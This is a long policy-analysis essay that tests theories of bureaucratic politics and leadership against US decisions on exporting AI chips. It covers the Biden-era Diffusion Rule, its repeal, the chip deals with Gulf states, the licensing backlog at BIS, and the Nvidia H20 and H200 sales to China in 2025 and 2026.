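The governmental politics model is associated with the maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit". Officials want their departments to have money, independence, good morale and broad responsibilities, and this shapes how they see the national interest. Commerce hears constantly from companies that lose sales when chip exports are restricted, while Defense has to plan for a war against an enemy that may have bought the chips. If the maxim is right, the two departments should disagree about exports under almost any president.

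In 1970 Kalevi Holsti extended the idea of a role to whole countries. A national role conception is what a country's leaders believe it ought to do internationally, such as lead its region, mediate between others or be a faithful ally. Holsti identified these roles from leaders' speeches and statements. A government that sees its country as the leader of an alliance may supply its allies with chips even when the sale earns little. A government that values self-reliance may refuse foreign chips that its own companies want.

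Unlike a leader's personal beliefs, a role can outlast several leaders, though a determined leader can redefine it. Speeches are unreliable evidence of a role, because a government may cite one to justify something it did for money. The evidence is stronger if leaders described the role before the decision arose and then kept to it even when that harmed their other interests.

### How much the President controls

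Krasner objected that officials often do not take the positions that their departments' interests would suggest. During the missile crisis, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara took a much more peaceful position than the military. Two of Kennedy's most important advisers, his brother Robert and Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to him and had no department's interests to defend. In the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the Secretary of Defense pressed for diplomacy while the Secretary of State defended the military.

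One reply is that a Secretary of Defense has a different job from a general. He manages a budget, answers to the President and has to consider the diplomatic cost of a war, so he can disagree with his generals without contradicting the maxim. However, this defence works only if someone has specified beforehand what each post requires. Otherwise, any opinion can be attributed to the official's post. Krasner notes that Allison himself retreated from the maxim by allowing that officials bring personal "baggage" to their posts.

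Krasner also denied that the President is just one bargainer among many. The President appoints the heads of departments, decides who has access to him and can dismiss people who resist. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy overruled his committee of advisers when it decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site that had shot down an American spy plane. Krasner argued that departments make policy on their own only when the President isn't paying attention. He thought it was wrong and dangerous to claim that the bureaucracy controls policy, because voters could not then hold the President responsible for its decisions.

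He found Allison more convincing about how governments carry out decisions. Kennedy personally ordered the Navy to pull the blockade in from 800 miles to 500, to give the Soviet leader more time. The Navy apparently failed to do so promptly, even though the crisis was taking up nearly all of the President's time.

No president can pay close attention to every export licence, so Krasner's argument implies that departments decide the routine cases and the President decides the few that reach him, such as sales of a well-known chip to China. If so, ordinary licensing should change little from one president to the next, while policy on the best-known products could change abruptly.

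Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examine the logic of the models more than the history of the crisis. They point out that officials can share a goal and still disagree about how to reach it. For example, two officials may both want the United States to stay ahead of China, but one thinks selling chips will keep China dependent and the other thinks it will help China catch up. Better evidence could settle that disagreement, whereas officials with conflicting goals would have to bargain. A dispute between Commerce and Defense is therefore weak evidence that either department is protecting its own interests.

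The research literature suggests two reasons why a president would bargain with people he can fire. Subordinates may have supporters elsewhere, particularly in Congress, who can make it politically damaging to overrule them, or they may know things that the president does not. Both are plausible in export control, where members of Congress follow China policy closely and few people in the White House can judge how much a chip would help a Chinese laboratory.

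Another objection is that Allison's view of routines is too negative. Bendor and Hammond argue that routines let organisations do what no individual could, and that the Navy could not have run a blockade without them. A well-designed organisation can also be more reliable than its parts. When the Navy developed the Polaris missile, it had several teams work independently on the same key component. If each of n teams succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

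The US Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review chip licences. If each department independently had an even chance of noticing that a buyer planned to divert the chips, at least one would notice in 15 cases out of 16. The real figure is probably lower, because the departments share much of their intelligence and can make the same mistake. Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms.

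Bendor and Hammond's most damaging criticism of the governmental politics model is that it has too many variables for anyone to isolate the effect of one. Historians can still use it as a checklist of whom to ask about and what those people might have wanted. But researchers who want to test it need a narrower claim, such as that the Defense Department will oppose a given sale whoever leads it.

### Separating the person from the post

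The simplest way to test a leader's influence is to compare successive leaders who face the same rival. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule it inherited from the Biden administration, although China remained the chief rival. But Trump also brought a different party, officials and supporters, which could also explain the reversal. The change from Kennedy to Johnson isolates the leader's influence better, because they belonged to the same party and Johnson kept many of Kennedy's advisers. When more than the leader changes, a researcher can partly separate a new president's influence by checking whether he held his view before he had a staff to supply it, and whether career officials changed their advice when he arrived.

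When one leader reverses himself, his background and his office stay the same, so neither can explain the change alone. Before the Trump administration reversed itself on the H20, for example, something else must have changed, such as the information available, the pressure from a company or a foreign government, or the people with access to the President. A leader's style might still explain a reversal, perhaps because he tends to agree with whoever spoke to him last, but this explanation needs evidence that the conversation came before the reversal and that the facts had not also changed. If the departments gave the same advice throughout, their interests cannot explain why the decision changed, though they may explain who resisted it.

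The sudden loss of an influential person comes closest to Jones and Olken's design, but few departures are as random as a heart attack. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Those reports could themselves have changed officials' attitude to the company, whoever was running it. His absence was also too short to show how Nvidia would behave under someone else. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him eleven days after he resigned, the day after Trump publicly called for his return.

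Comparing similar companies under different governments, such as DeepSeek in China and OpenAI in the United States, can show how much freedom executives have. If developers within each country treat foreign customers alike, but Chinese and American developers treat them differently, national circumstances probably matter more than executives' personalities. If two American developers with similar products and revenue choose opposite policies, their leaders' beliefs are a better explanation. Market position complicates the comparison, because a company that is behind may give away its model weights to attract users whatever its chief executive believes.

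Jones and Olken needed 57 leaders' deaths to detect an average effect, whereas most comparisons of AI decisions rest on one or two events, so the order of events within each case matters a great deal. The leadership account gains support if a leader already held an unusual view, his advisers opposed it, and policy followed his view rather than theirs. The organisational-role account gains support if successive holders of the same post made the same argument, especially if some of them had argued the opposite elsewhere.

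### Why anonymous accounts overstate personalities

Much of the evidence about recent export decisions comes from officials who speak to journalists anonymously. These officials remember who was in the meeting, who lost his temper and who telephoned the President afterwards. They are less likely to mention what everyone present took for granted, such as the rivalry with China or the limits of the law. Those conditions may have ruled out most of the options before the meeting began, but they stay the same from week to week, which makes them dull to recount and gives journalists nothing new to report.

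Officials also have reasons to slant their accounts. An official who lost an argument may prefer to say that a rival charmed the President than to admit that the rival had better evidence, and one who won may exaggerate his own influence. Readers could allow for this if they knew where the official worked, but anonymity often hides that. People may also be too ready to believe such stories. The sceptical views that Jones and Olken review include a psychological theory that powerful leaders are a social myth, which people accept because it satisfies their needs.

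Leaders' own accounts can have the opposite bias. Krasner observed that a leader may prefer to look ineffectual rather than evil, and so may blame the bureaucracy for a policy he chose. Whether an account stresses personalities or bureaucracy may therefore depend on whether it came from a frustrated subordinate or his boss.

Even a well-documented feud can matter less than it first appears. Allison blamed a struggle between the CIA and the Air Force over control of spy flights for a ten-day delay in the flight that discovered the Cuban missiles. Krasner checked the dates and found that engine failure and bad weather accounted for five of those days. Scholars were still obtaining new evidence about the crisis thirty years later, when Bendor and Hammond wrote.

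An anonymous account is more believable if it embarrasses the person who gave it, if someone from an opposing department confirms it, or if it matches a document written before anyone knew the outcome. Otherwise, it is better evidence of when people met and what they asked for than of why the government agreed.

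## American chips for the rest of the world: from worldwide quotas to deals with Gulf states

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both treated China as America's main rival in AI, and both worked under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but they used very different methods to decide how many American chips other countries could buy. Biden's officials set quotas for most of the world a week before they left office. Trump's officials dropped the quotas four months later and turned to deals with individual governments, starting with the Gulf monarchies.

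Winter-Levy described three options in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, between Trump's election and his inauguration. Supporters of what he calls a strategy of control want to keep the best chips and models within a small group of close allies. They worry that a host government could steal model weights from a data centre on its soil, or seize the building if it thought a breakthrough was near. Supporters of diffusion want American companies to sell widely before Chinese competitors arrive. They point to commercial satellites, where American export controls may have helped foreign rivals to grow. Supporters of leverage would sell chips in return for concessions, such as better protection of model weights, a break with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei or a vote at the United Nations.

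Much of this disagreement stems from different expectations of how fast AI will improve. If a decisive breakthrough is only a few years away, even a short delay for everyone else could justify a lot of lost business. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, the countries that use it most widely will gain most, and a supplier that restricts sales loses customers for little benefit. Winter-Levy thought the Biden administration was already moving towards using chips as leverage, and that this approach suited Trump's liking for deals. He added that Trump might not bargain very hard with the Gulf states because of his strong personal relationships with many of their leaders.

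### Controls on China, then on its neighbours' suppliers

Washington has tried to restrict China's access to advanced chips since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed controls on exports of the best AI chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. A year later it extended the controls to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China, as the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains.

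The 2023 controls also gave Washington something to bargain with. Microsoft wanted to work with G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and needed licences to ship the equipment. G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei technology, but the licences still took so long that Microsoft complained repeatedly. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that China was citing the delays as proof that the Americans were unreliable. Biden's officials eventually approved the Microsoft deal but never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government.

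Chip smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, which the 2023 controls did not cover. If the United States added controls there, smugglers could move again, perhaps to India or Latin America. A worldwide rule would spare officials from having to extend the controls each time smugglers moved.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS announced that rule on 13 January 2025. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that let most ordinary trade continue. It divided countries into three groups, which determined how much each country could buy.

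| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Britain, Japan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle group | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, the UAE | Limited by quotas and security conditions |
| Countries under arms embargoes | China, Russia | Already barred |

From 2025 to 2027, each country in the middle group could receive computing power equal to up to 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. BIS would approve licence applications by default until a country reached its limit. A company could also buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, under an exception meant for research and small businesses.

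Large cloud companies could exceed a country's quota if they became trusted operators, which required them to meet strict security standards and report extensively to BIS. American companies also had to keep most of their AI computing power in the United States. They could place no more than 25 percent of it in the middle group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country in that group. Trusted operators still could not build the largest data centres in much of the world, though the size limit was to rise each year.

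The rule also contained the first American export controls on model weights. They covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, except open-weight models. Companies could not store controlled weights in countries under an arms embargo. They could export them only to organisations headquartered in the United States' closest allies, and only under strict cybersecurity rules. Without these controls, a government that could not buy enough chips to train a leading model might have obtained the weights of an existing one.

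The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which BIS published in the Federal Register, cites government assessments that advanced models could help people with little expertise build chemical or biological weapons, and could also assist cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS also expected large economic and social benefits if vetted organisations ran the same models securely. These are mainly arguments for control, but the rule also gave the US leverage by offering a larger quota to governments that signed agreements, and its exceptions protected exports. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 article calls the rule a compromise among the three strategies.

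BIS issued the rule, but the White House also pushed for it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had promised a "new global approach to AI diffusion" for the administration's final months. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, publicly defended the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, so the officials who wrote the rule would be out of office before it restricted any sales.

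Industry objected at once. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, said the rule would control technology already common in gaming computers and do nothing for American security. Jason Oxman, who led the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, complained that officials had rushed a complex rule without properly consulting companies, and he urged the incoming administration to withdraw it. Israel and India, both friendly with Trump, were unhappy to be outside the top group.

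The Carnegie Endowment found the rule too strict in some places and too loose in others. It thought the 7 percent limit added little security, since trusted operators already faced the 25 percent limit and many other conditions, but that the licence-free allowance was generous enough to exploit. Thirty shell companies each buying 1,700 H100-equivalents a year could in principle collect 51,000, more than a country's basic quota for three years.

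### Dropped without a replacement

On 7 May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration planned to rescind the rule, and Trump said the same day that he might ease chip controls on Gulf countries, according to Export Compliance Daily. Six days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, and complained that the rule had given dozens of countries "second-tier status". Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export risks, observed that these reasons matched the industry's criticisms.

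The match between Nvidia's arguments and the government's is weak evidence that the company influenced the decision. The commercial account does predict this outcome, since Nvidia had openly asked for relief and got it. But a new administration rarely needs a company's encouragement to drop a rule its predecessor issued just before leaving office, and this one could do so before anyone had built a business around the quotas.

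BIS's press release only stopped enforcement of the Diffusion Rule and promised a replacement. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was a rule, so BIS should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Exporters who ignored it were relying on the government's promise not to punish them.

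Commerce drafted a replacement for the old rule, then withdrew it. In the meantime, BIS enforced the licence requirement for advanced chips only for embargoed countries, some other countries it considered risky, and companies headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank, had warned in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) that China would exploit the gaps, although it also thought the old rule too rigid for allies. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that sales to Chinese subsidiaries outside China needed a licence. FDD (2026) took this as a sign that American firms had already been making such sales.

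If so, the strategic account has a problem. A government that thought only about its rival would have closed the routes to China before or when it gave up the quotas, but Trump's officials left at least some doubt about those routes for a year.

### Chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Trump was in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule. That month the American and Emirati governments signed a framework for cooperation on AI. The UAE committed to make matching investments in American data centres, as BIS notes in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States overall.

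In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 has well over twice the computing power of an H100, so each company's allowance was probably larger than the basic quota for a country under the Diffusion Rule, though perhaps not larger than the doubled quota for a country with a government agreement.

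Supporters say the new method is stricter in other ways. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS's head during Trump's first term, praised the bureau for replacing national caps with tougher conditions for each licence in the Saudi and Emirati agreements. But the conditions are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with the published standards they replaced.

Trump also created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, which the government can support with loans and diplomacy. The programme follows Winter-Levy's strategy of diffusion and adds public money. It does not waive export controls, so companies may still have to wait for a licence to export a package to a country where BIS enforces the chip controls.

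The UAE obtained a way around that wait in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS moved the country out of two groups that it restricts because of missile and chemical or biological weapons concerns and into a group of favoured partners. Three kinds of buyer can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
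- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027. After that, they must have become American companies or have applied to keep their status.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists them as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Any other company in the UAE needs either a licence or BIS's approval to join the list. BIS considers the company's record of following the rules, along with American security and foreign policy interests. The separate bans on dangerous uses and users still apply to approved buyers. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country to watch for diversion.

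BIS justified the change partly by citing the war with Iran that began in February 2026, in which the UAE fought on the American side. Emirati officials had lobbied against the war, but the UAE joined it after Iran attacked the country with drones. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Emirati officials then asked the White House directly for better treatment, pointing out that India had won trade benefits after becoming a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a status the UAE had held since September 2024.

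When the rule came out, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that loyalty in a war does not make a data centre secure. His objection is a good one, because intercepting missiles shows that the Emirates will side with Washington against Iran but is little evidence that they can keep Chinese spies away from servers.

It is hard to tell how many chips have reached the Gulf. A licence allows a sale but does not show that the chips were shipped, and Commerce's announcement of July 2026 gives no figure for deliveries. Approved buyers no longer need to apply for each purchase, so future licensing figures will reveal even less about these buyers.

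### The Trump family's Emirati investors

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale, one of his largest sources of income in 2025.

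MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati state, used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The July 2026 rule mentions MGX in only one sentence, where BIS says it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the firm. This does not give MGX licence-free access, but such a promise to one named company is unusual in a rule about a whole country.

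Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, said at a House committee hearing that the arrangement looked like it could be an illegal "pay-to-play scheme". Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that BIS had given G42 free access to chips despite reports of diversion to China. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who has run BIS since March 2025, told the House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives. He called the agreement one of the administration's most significant achievements.

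The timing makes the allegation more plausible for the first deal than for the second. The investment came four months before the framework of May 2025 but eighteen months before the upgrade of July 2026, and by then the UAE had fought in an American war. India's earlier upgrade also shows that a military partner can get better terms in the ordinary way. But Kessler's answer covers only his own conversations, and a president could help his business partners without sending them to the head of BIS.

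Emirati officials had lobbied for chips throughout Biden's last two years, so their interest doesn't explain why Washington later became more willing to agree. Internal advice from early 2025 could help to explain the change, especially if departments recommended tighter limits and Trump overruled them. Without such records, the payments establish that Trump had a private reason to favour the UAE, but not that he acted on it.

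### The queue at BIS

A president who wants to export more chips still needs staff to process the licences. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment article, published five days before BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, warned that replacing it with separate deals would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. It predicted that the result would be either poor deals or a backlog that unintentionally blocked exports.

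A licensing backlog followed, partly because of the bargains. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, Transport Topics' reprint of a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026, cites more than twenty anonymous sources and reports that nearly a fifth of the 218 people in the unit that writes rules and handles licences had left. They included at least fifteen licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences. Early in Trump's term, officers were ordered to suspend licensing, and the pause lasted for months. The Semiconductor Industry Association told Commerce that exporters had billions of dollars in goods waiting, some bound for allied countries.

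The sources also blamed senior officials. Kessler's predecessors rarely looked at individual applications, but he insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every one. Companies that complained said he told them to call him. Several people said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final say as well. Someone familiar with the bureau's operations denied the account of Lutnick's role and said closer control had not caused a backlog. That person attributed the drop in processed licences partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. A White House spokesman said the government had stopped "lackadaisically rubberstamping" decisions that affect national security.

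Measured by average processing time, almost all of the slowdown in export licensing happened before Trump returned to office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023 and 62 days in 2025, an increase that Warren blames on the current leadership in her letter. But BIS gives an average of 60 days for 2024, when Biden was still president. The bureau had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, even though its workload had grown a lot, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

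Even so, the average probably hides some of the longest waits, because it counts only applications that BIS has finished. Companies surveyed by the US-China Business Council (2026) had applications that had been pending for one to two years. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. But CSIS received only 31 usable responses and recruited through trade groups that want faster licensing, so companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The true delay for an advanced chip is probably longer than BIS's average for all goods and shorter than the CSIS survey indicates.

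Some of the waiting also looks deliberate, and if so, more staff would not shorten it. Several exporters told CSIS that licences for China seemed stuck at the last stage until BIS's leaders decided on a policy. Companies that sold mainly to China reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, though the second group had only seven companies and Chinese cases may need more scrutiny.

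Trump got his way on the UAE by removing the need for a licence. BIS expects the rule to save about fifty applications a year out of roughly 30,000, so it will barely shorten the queue for anyone else, though it may be worth billions of dollars to the companies on the list. This fits well with Krasner's argument about the Cuban missile crisis, that a president can settle the few questions that hold his attention while his departments handle the rest in their own way. But the version of the institutional account that counts veto points doesn't explain what happened at BIS, which could delay a licence by failing to finish the work, even if no rival department blocked it.

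### Same rival, different methods

Both administrations wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, and both accepted that China should not have the best American chips. In *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, Steptoe expected from the start that some form of strict control would survive for this reason. The strategic account explains that continuity. It also helps explain the UAE case, because the UAE and the United States share an enemy, which is one of Kroenig's conditions for supplying sensitive technology. It is much less useful for explaining why one administration chose quotas and the other chose deals, because a strategist could defend either as the best way to preserve an American lead.

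The change of method fits the leadership account better. Winter-Levy predicted it before Trump took office, based on Trump's habit of linking unrelated issues and his ties to Gulf rulers, so the explanation wasn't made to fit the decision afterwards. But Biden's officials had also bargained over chips, and their rule offered a doubled quota to governments that signed agreements. Biden had used bargaining within a general system, and Trump made it the main policy. His party and his advisers had changed as well, and by 2026 so had the military situation, so his personal contribution was probably smaller than the contrast between the two policies suggests.

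The commercial account explains the end of the Diffusion Rule well but the backlog poorly, since an administration that simply served exporters would not have left chipmakers waiting for months to ship to Canada, Japan and Britain. The account fits the evidence better if it specifies which exporters the administration served. The largest American technology companies won licence-free access to the UAE, while some firms in the CSIS survey were paying lawyers with personal connections at BIS just to learn the status of their applications.

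Regime type explains the least about which countries can get American chips. Biden's rule put India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, all democracies, in the same group as the UAE, an absolute monarchy. Trump's officials then placed the UAE alongside European countries, South Korea and India. The UAE still faces stricter conditions than most democracies, since a private company in Abu Dhabi needs a licence or a place on the list, while one in Warsaw currently needs neither. But BIS's stated reasons for moving the UAE were about military cooperation, trade and preventing diversion, not how the country is governed. The July 2026 rule did not benefit Saudi Arabia, which is also a monarchy with money to spend on data centres.

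## Sales of AI chips to China, 2025 to mid-2026

Trump could present the Emirates, but not China, as an ally that had earned its chips. Yet after several reversals, his administration let Chinese companies apply to buy chips far better than any China could make. Howard Lutnick ran the Commerce Department and Jensen Huang ran Nvidia throughout, and China remained an autocracy, so none of these facts can explain why the policy kept changing.

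| Date | Chip | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia H20 | BIS requires a licence, which stops sales |
| July 2025 | H20 | The administration promises licences |
| August 2025 | H20 and AMD's MI308 | Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agree to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China |
| October 2025 | Nvidia Blackwell | Trump decides not to discuss it with Xi Jinping |
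| December 2025 | Nvidia H200 | Trump allows sales in return for 25 percent |
| January 2026 | H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips | BIS replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review |

### What each chip can do

An AI chip's usefulness depends largely on how many calculations it makes per second and how fast it reads from memory. Training a model depends mostly on calculation speed. A finished model produces its answer in small pieces and has to read its weights from memory for each one, so memory speed often limits how fast it answers.

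The American controls of October 2023 limited chips' calculation speed much more than their memory, and Nvidia designed the H20 to take advantage of this. The H20 makes about 15 percent as many calculations per second as the H200 but reads memory about 83 percent as fast. It is therefore poor for training models but good for running existing ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* calls it formidable for running models, especially with Nvidia's software. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that opposed restricting the H20, described its specifications as comparable to those of the H100, but only its memory is comparable.

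The H200 is the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, the one before Blackwell. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, a speaker estimated that it was six times better than the best chip then available in China, and that China did not plan to make an equivalent chip for two years. Nvidia also proposed a weaker Blackwell chip for China, the B30A.

### The H20, from ban to revenue share

When BIS stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock, according to Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*. *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (RCR Wireless, 2025) puts the eventual charge at $4.5 billion. The decision fits the strategic account better than the view that Nvidia wrote the government's policy, because it hurt Nvidia and withheld a chip that would have helped a rival use AI on a large scale. The early Trump administration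 also employed many long-standing China hawks, according to Miller (2025), in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China*.

The ban also came during a trade war. By late May the United States had blocked sales of chip-design software, aircraft parts and chemicals to China. China had suspended exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need. It supplies about 90 percent of the world's total.

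In mid-July Huang announced that officials had assured him of H20 licences. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the reversal to his personal lobbying. Huang had argued that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none, and he had met Trump shortly before the reversal. But the administration also relaxed its controls on design software and aircraft parts, which were not Nvidia's concern, to get China to release rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the chip controls a "negotiating chip", and Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst, told Gordon that the licences were part of the trade truce. Huang may have persuaded Trump to include the H20 among the concessions, but Trump was making concessions because of the truce.

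Lutnick publicly justified the sales by dismissing the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip and saying he wanted to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين* reports that he and other officials also claimed Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20 or better, and that some officials privately objected to any such sales. The two justifications are in tension because, if such chips were already available, selling the H20 gave China little it didn't already have, but Chinese developers also had little reason to become dependent on it, unless they valued Nvidia's software more than its hardware.

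David Sacks, the investor who advised the White House on AI, made a more strategic version of the dependence argument. He said that if American companies left China, Huawei would take the market and use the profits to compete with them everywhere else. Bessent made a similar argument in August, warning against letting Huawei build a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

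The revenue share came a month after the promise of licences, so revenue cannot explain the July reversal. Wang saw it as a chance to raise money from a decision Trump had already made. Bessent called it a "beta test" that the government could extend to other industries.

It was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports and a statute bars BIS from charging for licences, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, objected to setting any price, telling The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation".

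### Why Trump did not offer Blackwell

In August Trump suggested that he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened Blackwell chip. Huang lobbied for Blackwell sales, and Trump wanted to raise the request when he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025), which draws on interviews with current and former officials, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others told Trump before the meeting that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's data centres. Lutnick and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, also opposed the sales. With nearly all of his top advisers against the idea, Trump dropped it.

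This refusal is the best evidence that Trump and Huang did not settle chip policy between themselves. Trump was inclined to agree, and Huang, the head of the world's most valuable company, had asked him to. The refusal also counts against the organisational-role account, on which the Commerce Secretary and the Trade Representative should both have supported Nvidia. However, both were also leading the trade talks that autumn. The United States was already preparing other concessions in return for rare-earth magnets, and a negotiator has no reason to add a valuable concession that the deal does not need.

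The account comes from anonymous officials, and those on the winning side had reason to overstate their victory. Greer was less categorical in public. *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) quotes him as saying on the flight home that Nvidia would talk to China and see what was possible. But nobody disputes that Blackwell stayed off the agenda, and the chip was still banned in mid-2026.

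By late November officials were discussing the H200 instead. Lutnick said Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would decide himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025).

### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

Congress came close to limiting that choice. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version of the annual defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Nvidia lobbied against the act. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have had priority, supported it. In early December House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the final bill. The White House had also opposed it, so it is unclear how much Nvidia could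 have achieved alone.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. He said the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). News reports also attributed the decision partly to Huawei's apparent progress.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House's China committee, challenged that reasoning in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He wrote that Huawei's best chip, the 910C, had not really been made in China, because its critical parts came from factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Huawei had used shell companies to get some of those parts, and Washington had since acted to cut off that supply. Moolenaar predicted that Huawei's next chip would be a step backwards (Reuters, *US lawmaker demands details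 on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). If he was right, Trump gave up part of the American advantage because of progress that Huawei could not repeat on its own.

Huang has since said under oath that Trump asked for 50 percent of the proceeds, Huang offered 15, and Trump settled on 25, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democratic critic of the sales, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later told members of Congress that he had warned the company there was no legal way simply to hand profits to the government (The New Republic, *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*).

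The administration found a way to keep the deal despite the ban on export taxes. Nvidia makes most H200s in Taiwan. If it ships them to the United States for a security inspection before sending them to China, the government can collect its 25 percent as an import tariff, as Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* explains.

After giving way over Blackwell in October, Trump approved the H200 in December partly as a compromise of sorts. The chip was much better than anything China could make but a generation behind what American companies were buying. The summit was also over, so his trade negotiators had less to lose. Opposition inside the government may have continued. Meeks said at the time that Trump had acted over the objections of his own national security team, according to IANS's *Trump’s chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025), but he did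 not say who had objected. If he is right, advisers were able to block sales of the newest chips but not the H200.

### Writing the conditions

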